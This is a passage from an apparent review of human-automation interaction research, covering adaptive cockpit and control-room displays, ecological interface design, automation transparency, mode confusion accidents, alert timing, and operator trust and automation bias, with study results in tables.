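Boeing tested the associate in a full-mission simulator in Mesa, Arizona, in February and March 1998. Four crews of two pilots trained for two weeks, averaging 10.8 hours in the simulator and 13.9 in the classroom. Each crew flew 14 short scenarios, half with the associate, and then four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, two of them with it. People played wingmen, artillery and headquarters, and the crews chose their own tactics. The helicopter had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting systems with and without the associate, so the comparison was not simply between new equipment and old.

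The pilots rated their workload on NASA-TLX after the missions. The average was 46 with the associate and 57 without it, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). The table shows five of the six scales.

| Scale | Without the associate | With the associate | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 54 | 40 | Yes |
| Time pressure | 62 | 46 | Yes |
| Effort | 63 | 49 | Yes |
| Frustration | 53 | 46 | No |
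| Own performance | 35 | 42 | No |

Mental demand also fell significantly. The pilots separately rated how effective they had been at four kinds of mission task, on a scale from 1 to 5, and scored themselves more than half a point higher with the associate. This seems to conflict with the performance scale in the table, which showed no significant difference. Miller suggests that on NASA-TLX, pilots may have judged themselves against what they should have achieved with the cockpit they had.

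Before the test, the team set 3.5 out of 5 as the lowest acceptable average rating for a display function. The four functions were page selection, symbol selection, window placement and map scaling, and three of them reached that rating. The map scaling rating is not quite comparable with the others, because for that function the pilots rated their own situation awareness instead of the function's usefulness. On average, the pilots reported overriding or correcting the functions between "seldom" and "now and then", and symbol selection needed the least correction.

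The crews found the intent inference fairly accurate, though the simulation included it for only one task, responding to contact with an enemy. They said the software "frequently" recognised that task when it should (4.15 out of 5). They said it wrongly switched to that task, when they meant to continue past the enemy, between "seldom" and "now and then" (2.40). The task panel scored between 4.0 and 4.4 for usefulness, though some pilots complained of too little training with it. All eight pilots left every display function on throughout the full missions, although they could have turned any of them off.

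These results are good evidence that trained pilots can accept a display that rearranges itself and is sometimes wrong, but much weaker evidence that it makes crews fight or fly better. Only eight pilots took part, they knew when they had the associate, and Miller reported their ratings before the team had finished analysing the performance data. Pilots' opinions may be a poor guide to performance, since the helicopter pilots at Delft preferred the display that led to their worst decisions. Leaving the functions on is behaviour and not just opinion, but pilots may feel they ought to use a system they have come to evaluate.

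The reduction in workload cannot be credited to the display manager alone, because the associate also combined sensor data and suggested routes, tactics and sensor settings, and the crews had either all of these functions or none. The project ran out of time and money for automatic task allocation, so the simulation did not test the second step of the process.

The associate later made a two-hour first flight in a modified Apache, according to Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate completes first flight in Apache Longbow*. Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program* reported that when the programme ended, the Army and Boeing passed its results to a project for an unmanned combat aircraft.

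### Displays built around the operator's job

Better evidence on performance comes from the NASA satellite centre that Christine Mitchell's group studied. Before the group built OFMspert, Mitchell and her colleague Saisi redesigned the displays using the same model of the operator's functions.

The conventional workstation had three monitors and more than 150 pages of text and numbers, organised by equipment. To check one link, an operator might read that it had received 14,897 blocks of data, 143 of them with errors, then look again later to see whether the numbers were changing as they should. According to the model, the operator's main job was to make sure good data kept flowing, so Mitchell replaced the counts with pictures of the rate of flow and the build-up of errors.

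The new workstation had two monitors. One showed a tap for each satellite link, drawn to reflect the worst condition anywhere along the link. The operator could open a more detailed picture to find the faulty component. The other monitor helped with repairs. If a component called RUP3 failed, the operator could enter "Help Replace RUP3", and the computer would search the schedules for replacements that were working and free for long enough. The operator chose the replacement and could always ask for more information.

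The table gives the main results from Mitchell's *Model-Based Displays for Satellite Ground Control*. Most of the differences were significant at p < 0.01.

| Measure (average per session) | Conventional, with keyboard | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect a hardware failure | 56 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Time to detect that data had stopped because of a software fault | 312 seconds | 57 seconds |
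| Time to detect a reduced flow of data | 399 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Time to detect a high error count | 357 seconds | 206 seconds |
| Time to deal with a problem in the automatic schedule | 76 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Schedule conflicts caused by the operator | 0.70 | 0.16 |

The operators managed this under about five times the centre's normal workload. The largest improvements were in detecting faults that did not show up as failed equipment. With the old displays, operators had to infer these faults from changes in the numbers, which took more than five minutes on average.

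The experiment does not show that the gains came from changing the displays. Drawing data flow as a tap would help even if the picture always stayed in the same place. The repair information appeared when the operator asked for it. Most of the benefit may have come from organising information around the job instead of the equipment, which a designer can do without giving software authority to rearrange the screen. Measuring what automatic changes add would require a second group of operators who see the same pictures but arrange the displays themselves.

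### What rearrangement can cost

Operators can find a reading at a glance when they know where it is. They lose some of this habit if the reading moves, even when the new position is better for the task. Suppose a correct automatic page change saves a pilot 3 seconds of pressing buttons, while an unwanted one wastes 6 seconds because the pilot has to notice it, bring back the old page and start reading again. The changes save time overall only if the pilot wants more than two-thirds of them. The Army's designers tried to protect habits by keeping windows close to their usual positions, but after the simulation they listed more predictable window positions as a needed improvement.

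Changing a display can also mislead the operator. On a map with a radius of 10 centimetres, an aircraft 5 centimetres from the centre is 50 nautical miles away at the long range in Abeloos and colleagues' example. At the short range, it is 5 nautical miles away. A pilot who misses the change of scale misjudges the distance by a factor of ten. Displays change most when tasks change, which is often when operators are busiest and most likely to miss the new display setting. With a fixed display, however, the operator has to find the right page by hand at the same busy moment.

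Hidden information is a more serious problem. During a collision advisory, Abeloos and colleagues would show only the threatening aircraft, since other traffic is a distraction. But a pilot about to climb may want to know about another aircraft overhead. *A Process Method for the Design of "Intelligent" Man-Machine Interfaces* (Kolski, Tendjaoui and Millot, 1992) describes a display manager for industrial plants that uses rules to decide what to show, when and how. The rules take into account the state of the plant, the severity of the situation, and the operator's task, skill and requests. In an "uncommon" upset, the manager can suppress every alarm that does not affect production or safety.

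Filtering alarms would spare the operator a flood of irrelevant ones, and Amazu and colleagues found fewer errors with filtered alarms, which is weak evidence in its favour. But somebody has to decide beforehand which alarms matter. That judgement is least reliable in an uncommon upset, because an alarm that is irrelevant to every fault the designers considered may be the first sign of a fault they did not consider.

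### The ecological alternative

*Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) starts from the same difficulty, distinguishing familiar events, rare events that designers have anticipated, and events that nobody has anticipated. Designers usually pick a set of faults and work out what an operator needs to see to diagnose each one. This method cannot cover faults outside the set, and an adaptive display that chooses information for known tasks has the same limit.

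They propose instead to display the plant's constraints, which are the relationships that hold whenever it is working properly. Some come from physical laws and others from the plant's purpose and construction. A fault breaks at least one of them, so an operator who can see the constraints can tell that something is wrong even if nobody predicted the fault.

Suppose 100 kilograms of liquid flow into a refinery tank each minute and 92 flow out. The contents should increase by 8 kilograms a minute. If the level stays the same, that liquid is going somewhere else. A conventional display might show the two flows and the level as normal, each on its own diagram. An ecological display would draw all three as one figure, in which the missing 8 kilograms appear as a gap. The operator still has to find the cause, since a faulty flow meter would produce the same gap as a leak.

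Vicente and Rasmussen decide which constraints to show by describing a plant at five levels: its purposes, the flows of mass and energy, general functions such as cooling, the equipment, and the equipment's appearance and location. An operator can move up a level to see why something matters, or down a level to see how the plant achieves it. An operator who sees too little heat leaving the reactor could move down to the cooling function, then to a stopped pump, then to the pump's location. The display should also let operators handle routine work by eye and save deliberate reasoning for problems that need it.

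Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested the idea in a full-scope simulator of a boiling water reactor. Six licensed crews came from a plant identical to the simulated one. The new displays covered only the turbine side, so the researchers analysed the performance of each crew's turbine operator. They compared three designs:

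- **Traditional displays** reproduced the plant's original wall panels, with diagrams of pipes and equipment, on a computer screen.
- **Advanced displays** added small trend graphs and some graphics that combined several readings.
- **Ecological displays** showed the plant's constraints, including its balances of mass and energy.

Each crew worked through six scenarios, and plant procedures covered the faults in only three of them. In every scenario, the crew monitored for 5 to 10 minutes before the first alarm, then spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with the disturbance. An expert awarded points for actions that matched a solution written in advance, and the researchers adjusted the scores statistically for differences in workload.

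The operators did markedly better with the ecological displays while monitoring for faults that no procedure covered, but the displays made little difference in any other condition. This combined effect of display, type of scenario and phase was significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. Averaged over all conditions, the type of display had no significant effect (p = 0.41).

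The advantage appeared where the theory predicts, before any alarm had sounded and without a procedure to follow. The theory also predicts that operators will solve unfamiliar problems better, but they did not do so once the alarms began. The result is based on only six scores per display, because each operator used each display in only one scenario without procedures. Operators had six hours of training on the first day and a one-hour refresher on the second, which may be too little to learn to solve problems with an unfamiliar display.

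In the same group's analysis of situation awareness, ecological displays similarly improved awareness only when no procedure applied. The researchers suggested adding task-specific displays. Vicente and Rasmussen's approach also allows for this, because they treat adjustment to context as a separate problem whose solutions designers should combine with their method. A control room can therefore use both ecological and adaptive displays, with a fixed overview of the plant's constraints on one screen and pages for the current task on another.

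### Rules for a display that changes

No experiment described here compares an adaptive display with an ecological one, or with an equally good display that operators arrange themselves. The evidence still supports some practical limits:

- **Redesign before automating.** Organise the information around the operator's job first. Mitchell and Saisi's results suggest that this may provide much of the benefit, and it doesn't require the software to guess what the operator is doing.
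- **Keep a fixed overview.** The main balances, the alarms and other safety-critical readings should stay in the same place whatever task the software infers. Lau and colleagues' results support this for early signs of unfamiliar faults.
- **Choose among familiar arrangements.** The Army's pilots rated their display as almost always predictable, and they tolerated its occasional mistakes. Miller thinks the predictability may be one reason for the tolerance.
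- **Let the operator correct the task as well as the page.** The task panel was simple, and pilots found it useful.
- **Change when the task changes, and leave the display alone in between.** A minimum time between changes would also prevent the flicker that affects other adaptive aids.
- **Mark what is hidden.** If the software removes traffic or alarms, the screen should show how many items are missing, and one action should bring them all back. This rule rests on reasoning about unforeseen events, since none of these experiments tested it.
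- **Filter less when the situation fits no known task.** The software has no sound basis for deciding what is irrelevant to a problem that it cannot identify.

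## Showing the operator what the aid is doing and why

Transparency is the extent to which an aid shows its current activity, its reasons and its expected next steps. Operators have to supervise the aid as well as the process, so as the aid does more, they need more information about the aid itself, such as a notice that it has hidden six alarms.

An operator who has to supervise an aid needs to see into it, but some engineers use "transparent" to mean almost the opposite. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) distinguishes seeing into automation from seeing through it. Designers of remote-controlled equipment and computer networks call a system transparent when users can work through it without noticing it, which is how Boeing intended MCAS to work.

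### Four kinds of information and three tiers

An aid can show four kinds of information about itself:

- **Current activity and mode.** What is it doing, and which settings is it following? The Army helicopter's panel of inferred tasks answered part of this question.
- **Reasons.** Which readings or rules led to the action?
- **Expected next steps.** What will it do next, and what should happen as a result?
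- **Uncertainty and limits.** How reliable is the conclusion, and what has the aid left out?

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory arranged such information in three tiers, which correspond roughly to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Each tier includes the ones before it. The table applies the tiers to one alert from the imaginary refinery aid.

| Tier | What it adds | Text of the alert |
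|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals and current actions | Automatic mode. Cutting the feed by 10% to keep the reactor below its temperature limit. |
| 2 | Reasoning | All three thermometers show a rise of 6°C in four minutes. |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, often with uncertainty | The temperature should peak in three minutes, 5°C below the limit. If it does not, a second cut will follow. This assumes that every cooling pump is running. |

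An operator who knows that a maintenance crew has isolated a pump would find nothing wrong in the first two tiers. The problem appears in the last sentence of the third tier, which a busy operator may not reach. A designer could put the assumption first or keep it permanently on the screen.

The tiers are a useful checklist, but there is little evidence that each one improves performance. Skraaning and colleagues found that designers had put the same kind of information in different tiers, sometimes within a single display, which makes experiments hard to compare. In the studies published by 2020, performance did not always improve as the model predicts, and most effects on workload were weak or statistically insignificant.

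### Mode confusion

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine interprets a command. Mode confusion occurs when the operator acts as if the machine were in a different mode.

In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg in the dark. Its pilots could use one knob to set either the angle of descent or the vertical speed, depending on the mode. The approach called for an angle of 3.3 degrees, which the control panel would show as "-3.3". In vertical-speed mode, "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft descended at about that speed, roughly four times as fast as it should have, and hit a mountain. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board.

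The French investigators could not establish exactly how the crew had commanded this descent, but mode confusion was one of their main explanations. The panel showed the mode, but two very different descents looked nearly the same on it. Airbus later changed the panel to display vertical speed with all four digits. For such cases, Jalaeian and colleagues offer the heuristic that an operator should be able both to notice a signal and to tell it apart from the others.

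If this explanation is right, the crew at Strasbourg had left the aircraft in the wrong mode. Automation can also change mode by itself. In 1994 Nadine Sarter and David Woods described cockpit automation as "strong and silent" because it can carry out long sequences of actions and change modes without a new command, but gives the pilot little feedback about these changes. Such a system is easier to supervise if it announces what it is doing, and limiting what it can do reduces the harm it can cause when it is silent. Earl Wiener had reported in 1989 that pilots of highly automated aircraft often asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Chen's three tiers cover these questions in the same order.

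Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty lost its satellite position signal when an antenna cable frayed. The autopilot switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading, and stopped correcting for wind and tide. The equipment did not display the loss of signal prominently, and the ship drifted miles off course and ran aground near Nantucket, causing $7 million in damage and lost revenue. Parasuraman and Miller point out that a human navigator would have reported losing the signal, so the officers could easily take silence to mean that all was well.

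### Three experiments with nuclear crews

If the problem is that the automation works silently, displaying its activity should help. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) tested this in three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators.

The first two experiments studied automation, such as interlocks and controllers, that acts on individual plant components. The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the component it affected and had extra pages for monitoring controllers and programs in detail. The second experiment also used verbal messages.

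In the third experiment, a single software agent carried out the procedures for starting the whole plant from cold. The crew monitored the agent and stepped in when it was interrupted. In the transparent condition, separate displays showed the agent's current step, its alerts, the actions it had to take and those it had already taken. In the other condition, operators had to work out what was happening from the plant's readings.

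The table gives the direction of the results, as summarised in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 studies by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir.

| Measure | Transparent component automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Transparent agent (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detecting deviations in the process | Better | Worse |
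| Achieving the goals of the task | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better only in experiment 2, when messages gave the cause of a failure | No difference |

Crews with the agent's displays also checked the plant's own information less often. The difference may therefore arise because a separate display draws attention away from the plant, while information next to a valve appears where the operator is already looking. A list of the agent's actions also doesn't show whether the plant responded as intended. If the agent orders a valve to close and the valve sticks, the list may look normal while the plant's readings do not.

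The kind of information may matter too. In the first experiment, messages that identified the failed equipment but not the cause did not improve awareness. Awareness improved in the second experiment, when the messages included the cause. The agent's displays mostly showed activities and alerts, so they may have lacked the information operators found most useful.

The crew's job also changed, from running the plant with automatic help to supervising an agent that ran it. A better display may not make up for having less to do. None of these explanations is certain, because they compare separate experiments that used different tasks and displays. A direct test would compare two displays for the same agent, one on a separate screen and one that marks the agent's actions on the ordinary plant diagrams.

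### Effects on accuracy, workload and speed

Transparency has a better record when an aid gives advice and a person accepts or rejects it. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. They had 25 seconds for each decision. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was correct on 75% of the missions.

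On half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. On the other half, it also showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, the aid had included. If the aid had left out rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph.

| Measure | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 86% | 91% |
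| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (scale of 1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

All these differences were significant except the one for wrong advice. Over 100 missions, students would make about 87 correct choices with the more transparent display and 83 with the other. Nearly all the gain came from accepting good advice. This is disappointing for a safety measure, because the display contained the evidence of the aid's mistakes and students still missed more than a quarter of them. Stated confidence, which about half the students also saw, made no overall difference.

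The graphs explained the advice, but they also gave students adjusted scores that they would otherwise have had to calculate, so part of the gain may have come from extra help with the arithmetic. The students had also averaged about 83% in practice without any aid, the same as with the less transparent advice. They had less experience during practice, so even this comparison may overstate the aid's benefit.

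Professional navigators took longer to interpret a system that steers ships away from collisions and shallow water when they could see its reasoning. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested 34 navigators on 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display showed different combinations of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

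Greater transparency improved the navigators' awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic generally made everything harder, but navigators with a transparent display still understood the situation. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning.

The two experiments timed different tasks. The students had to solve a problem, and the display did some of the work for them. The navigators had to understand a decision the system had already made, and showing the reasoning gave them more to take in. An explanation is therefore more likely to save time if it replaces a check the operator would make anyway.

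### When to interrupt

Even a short explanation can arrive at a bad moment. A designer can calculate how long the aid can wait by working back from the deadline. Suppose the refinery's reactor will reach its temperature limit in 480 seconds. The operator needs 20 seconds to read the alert and 60 to decide and act, and cutting the feed takes 120 seconds to have an effect. With a safety margin of 60 seconds, the aid can wait up to 220 seconds for a pause, such as the end of a radio call. After that, it should interrupt the operator. If the reactor will reach the limit in only 200 seconds, the aid should interrupt immediately.

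The fire bell stays silent during takeoff for a similar reason, but its delay is fixed in advance. An adjustable delay depends on an estimate of what the operator is doing, and that estimate can be wrong in all the ways that intent inference can. The deadline limits the harm from a wrong estimate, because the alert appears by then even if the aid never detects a pause.

Jalaeian and colleagues recommend presenting alerts through different senses so that one signal does not mask another. A controller listening to a pilot may miss a spoken warning but notice a flashing symbol, while a pilot looking out of the window may need an audible one.

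### Announcing a handover

A handover is an interruption that gives the operator a job as well as a message. The nuclear regulator's guidelines call for early warning and confirmation. Operators also need to know the state of the work, or they will end up with "half a drill", like the pilot in Saunders and colleagues' experiment. The refinery aid could announce, "Feed valve returns to you in 30 seconds. Feed is at 81%, temperature is falling, and the second cooling pump still needs a restart." The aid should keep control until the operator accepts it, or move to a safe state if nobody does.

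Vogl and colleagues compared voluntary and forced handovers of tasks between pilot and automation, with 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. On a desktop simulator, the aviators steered a marker, watched for warning lights, managed fuel and answered radio calls. A model estimated their workload from the tasks in progress. With voluntary handovers, a switch turned red to suggest giving a task to the automation and green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided. With forced handovers, the system reassigned tasks automatically and the aviator could not change the assignment.

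The experimenters periodically froze the simulation and asked the aviators questions about it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the aviators' understanding averaged about 0.84 with voluntary handovers and 0.64 with forced ones. They also scored 69 out of 100 on the radio task with voluntary handovers and 44 with forced ones. The extra decisions did not significantly increase workload.

This is good evidence against switching tasks without involving the pilot, but the two conditions differed in several ways. Voluntary handovers came with a suggestion beforehand, while forced ones gave the pilot no choice or control. One of the questions about understanding was which tasks had recently been automated, and people who do the switching themselves have an advantage in answering it. A third condition, with forced handovers and a ten-second warning, would show how much of the benefit comes from the announcement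 alone.

### Automation etiquette

Parasuraman and Miller tested whether manners matter in a machine that makes no attempt to seem human. They had 16 people, some of them pilots, fly a simulator and manage its fuel by hand while an aid helped them diagnose engine faults. They varied the way in which the aid delivered its advice:

- **Good etiquette.** The aid gave a five-second warning before its advice, withheld the advice if the person was already making the check, and waited for them to finish one step before suggesting the next.
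- **Poor etiquette.** The aid interrupted without warning, recommended checks already in progress and urged the next step too early.

The aid's advice was correct for either six or eight out of ten faults. People diagnosed significantly more faults correctly when the aid was more reliable (p < 0.01) and when it had good etiquette (p < 0.05). They diagnosed almost as many faults correctly with the less reliable aid when it had good etiquette as with the more reliable aid when it had poor etiquette. Good etiquette also raised trust at both levels of reliability, so people may trust an aid with good etiquette more than its accuracy justifies.

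To check whether any interruption would have done the same harm, the researchers gave four more people general reminders to watch the engines. The results did not differ significantly between reminders that interrupted them and reminders that did not. Parasuraman and Miller concluded that the redundant, impatient instructions had caused the harm, but four people are too few to rule out an effect of interruption itself.

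A later experiment had a different result. In *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), poor etiquette made people rely more on the automation. This improved their performance when the automation was most capable, recommending actions and being right 80% of the time. But poor etiquette also raised workload and lowered people's confidence in themselves. An insistent aid may get people to do what it recommends, which helps when the recommendation is good. Designers therefore can't count on politeness to improve performance, but they have little reason to accept the extra workload of a rude aid. Withholding advice that the operator is already following has almost no downside, provided the aid can detect this reliably.

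### Explanations when there are only seconds to act

More explanation can worsen performance even without time pressure. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied people who guided a convoy with help from a route-planning agent. When people knew little else about the routes, seeing the agent's reasons made them less likely to accept its suggestions uncritically. But they became more likely to do so when additional information made the choice ambiguous, and performance fell.

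Time pressure makes the claim even harder to defend. The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment took about 11 seconds over each decision and had nothing else to do. A pilot should start a collision avoidance manoeuvre within 5 seconds, and has only one or two seconds to respond to an engine failure near V1. An explanation that shortens a 12-second decision by one second may be impossible to read in two seconds. Van de Merwe and colleagues also urge caution about showing a system's reasoning in time-critical work.

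Vogl and colleagues went further and recommended hiding explanations during demanding phases of flight. In half of their sessions, a panel showed the estimated workload, a forecast for the next five seconds and the thresholds for switching tasks. They concluded that this panel increased workload and reduced awareness. But their own averages do not support such a strong conclusion:

| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel |
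|---|---|---|
| Workload on NASA-TLX (0 to 100) | 61 | 61 |
| Monitoring the warning lights (0 to 100) | 65 | 67 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Predicting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

Only two of the ten workload measures, the monitoring score and a measure of multitasking efficiency, differed significantly between the displays, and both were better with the panel. The conclusion about workload came from a statistical combination of all ten measures, which is harder to interpret than the averages. The panel seems to have helped aviators look ahead but somewhat reduced their understanding of the current situation. This is a reason to simplify the panel, but weak evidence for removing it.

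Designers can also give the explanation when the operator can use it. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025, *Transparent systems, opaque results*) studied an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between ships. When the instructions before the task explained which factors the aid used, people followed its advice more often and performed better. The advice also had to make sense to them. In earlier work, people had often rejected advice to turn left in front of another ship because they had learned to turn right and pass behind it. Compliance rose substantially after the researchers built that rule into the aid.

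The full explanation of how the system handles an engine failure on the runway belongs in training, where pilots can learn which sensors it uses and when it will stop the aircraft. During takeoff, the display needs to show little more than the system's mode and, if the engine fails, a command such as Inagaki's "Abort". Pilots can review the reasons afterwards in a recording. An operator who has several minutes to decide can use the reasons and assumptions immediately. Showing them only on request saves space, but busy operators may not ask, so the display should show the one assumption most likely to be wrong from the start.

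A rule-based aid can display the rule and the readings that triggered its action. An aid based on a language model can write a fluent explanation on demand, but the explanation may not match the process that produced the advice. Operators benefit more from evidence they can check, such as the passages that the Brazilian Air Force assistant cites from its manuals, or the list of pumps that the refinery aid counted as running.

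## Trust calibration: relying on the aid as much as it deserves

Even with a clear explanation, the operator must still decide how far to rely on the aid. An operator who accepts too much of its advice lets its mistakes through, but rejecting good advice adds to the operator's own work.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude: the expectation that a human or machine agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as accepting the aid's advice or leaving it switched on. In their account, beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes what the operator intends to do, and circumstances affect whether the operator does it. A pilot may trust an aid but have no time to set it up, or distrust it but use it anyway because three other tasks are waiting.

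In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators did four trials of a desktop simulation with several tasks at once. Automation that was 70% or 90% reliable could take over any of four tasks. Aviators who were generally inclined to trust technology also reported more trust in this automation, but neither measure predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to follow a prompt to switch it on when their workload was high. Using the automation for an extra 10% of the time was associated with a task score about one point higher, but not with lower reported workload.

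With only 17 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate link between trust and use. But *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the wider literature and also found that people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance did. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for observing how operators use the aid.

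### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See distinguish three ways in which trust can match an aid's abilities:

- **Calibration** is the match between the level of trust and what the aid can do. If an operator expects the refinery aid to be right 85% of the time and it is, the operator's trust is well calibrated.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. An operator who expects 75% from an aid that achieves 60%, and 80% from one that achieves 95%, has poor resolution.
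- **Specificity** is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. An operator might trust the aid's temperature predictions but not its list of working pumps, or trust it less for an hour after a sensor fails.

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced the terms misuse and disuse for the resulting behaviour. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did after their ship lost its satellite signal. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give the example of paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Too much trust can lead to misuse and too little to disuse, but an overloaded operator may also accept bad advice without trusting it.

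### One hundred recommendations

Suppose the refinery aid makes 100 recommendations, 85 right and 15 wrong. The table shows what three imaginary operators do with them. A correct judgement means accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one.

| Operator | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Overall acceptance | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 85 of 85 | 15 of 15 | 100% | 85 |
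| Filters | 82 of 85 | 3 of 15 | 85% | 94 |
| Accepts 85% at random | 72 of 85 | 13 of 15 | 85% | 74 |

The second and third operators both accept advice at a rate equal to the aid's accuracy. But the third operator's choices are unrelated to whether the advice is good, and this operator does worse than the one who accepts everything. A manager who looked only at acceptance rates would conclude that the second and third operators were both perfectly calibrated.

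A better measure of reliance is the percentage of right recommendations an operator accepts minus the percentage of wrong ones they accept. The filtering operator accepts 96% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, a difference of 76 percentage points. For the other two operators, the difference is about zero. To calculate it, someone must establish afterwards which recommendations were right, which is easy in a simulator but often difficult in a working plant.

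Accepting every recommendation is sometimes reasonable. If the operator has no time to check and would choose well only 70% of the time without help, following an aid that is right 85% of the time is the better policy. The operator may know that 15 of every 100 recommendations are wrong but be unable to tell which.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an automatic system less than its reliability and the consequences of a failure warrant. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied it with a flight simulation in which 24 people tracked a target and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. The first group detected 33% of the automation's failures, and the second detected 82%. When people only had to watch the engines,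 they detected nearly all of the failures. They could therefore see the failures when they looked, and missed them because of how they divided their attention between tasks.

The psychologist Neville Moray pointed out that a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. An operator who divides attention sensibly between ten instruments will sometimes be looking at the wrong one. A trusting attitude also does not reliably lead to missed failures. Lee and See cite another experiment by Singh's group, in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53% of failures when the automation's reliability was constant, compared with 19% for those who scored low. The NASA paper *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* notes that earlier observations suggested people look less at automation they trust, but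 that evidence on the relationship is scarce.

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as a readiness to defer to an aid even when other evidence contradicts it. This bias can cause an operator to miss a problem that the aid does not flag (an error of omission) or to follow wrong advice (an error of commission).

In 1998 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues used a simulator to test how 25 airline pilots responded when automation missed a problem or reported a false one. The pilots overlooked about 55% of the problems that the automation failed to report, such as an altitude change that had not taken effect. The simulator also displayed a false engine-fire message without any other signs of fire. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although pilots had said that such a message alone would not be enough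 reason to do so. About two-thirds of them remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared. Warning some of the pilots that they would have to justify their performance made no significant difference.

The experiment with pilots had no comparison group without automation, so it could not show how many of the problems they would have overlooked anyway. Skitka and colleagues made that comparison a year later with students. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it missed, while those who had only the gauges responded to 97% of the same events. Both groups could see the same gauges, so having the aid made students worse at noticing what it missed.

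### Misses and false alarms

An operator relies on a warning system by responding when it sounds and by doing other work when it is silent. In theory, each kind of error should reduce one of these forms of reliance. If the refinery aid often misses overheating, the operator has to keep checking the thermometers even when it is silent. The operator responds slowly or not at all if it often gives false alarms.

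Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested how misses and false alarms affect reliance on an aid. Participants tracked a target while an imperfect aid monitored a set of gauges. As expected, misses mainly made people rely less on the aid's silence. False alarms made them rely less on both its silence and its alarms, and harmed overall performance more. One explanation is that everyone notices a false alarm but may not notice a miss. Another is that trust has poor specificity, so annoyance with the alarms lowers trust in the whole aid.

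A missed collision is far worse than an unnecessary warning, so the loss of trust from false alarms does not by itself justify tolerating more misses. False alarms will also remain common wherever real problems are rare, just as most of an accurate error monitor's alerts can be false when errors are rare.

False alarms don't always lead professionals to ignore a warning system. In 2009 Wickens and colleagues examined radar records of almost 500 conflict alerts at five US air traffic control centres. Nearly half of the alerts were false, but controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore real ones. Controllers could see the aircraft on their own displays and had often begun to resolve the conflict before the alert sounded. Pilots flying in cloud couldn't check the warnings from early ground proximity warning systems in this way, and some crews disconnected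 the systems.

### Trust in automated nuclear procedures

Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, tested whether a higher level of automation changes trust as well as workload. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, give a fuller account of the experiment for the US nuclear regulator. Forty-five students worked twice through a simulated emergency procedure for a loss of all AC power, with 25 steps each time, such as checking that a valve was shut. The aid gave its own evaluation of each step and was wrong on two of the 25. The researchers told the students it was highly reliable but not perfect. The students also had to watch 12 gauges and acknowledge any that fell below 20%.

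In one condition, the aid needed the student's approval before it went on. In the other, it went ahead unless the student overruled it within a set time.

| Measure | Approval | Veto | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure (0 to 100) | 19 | 28 | Yes |
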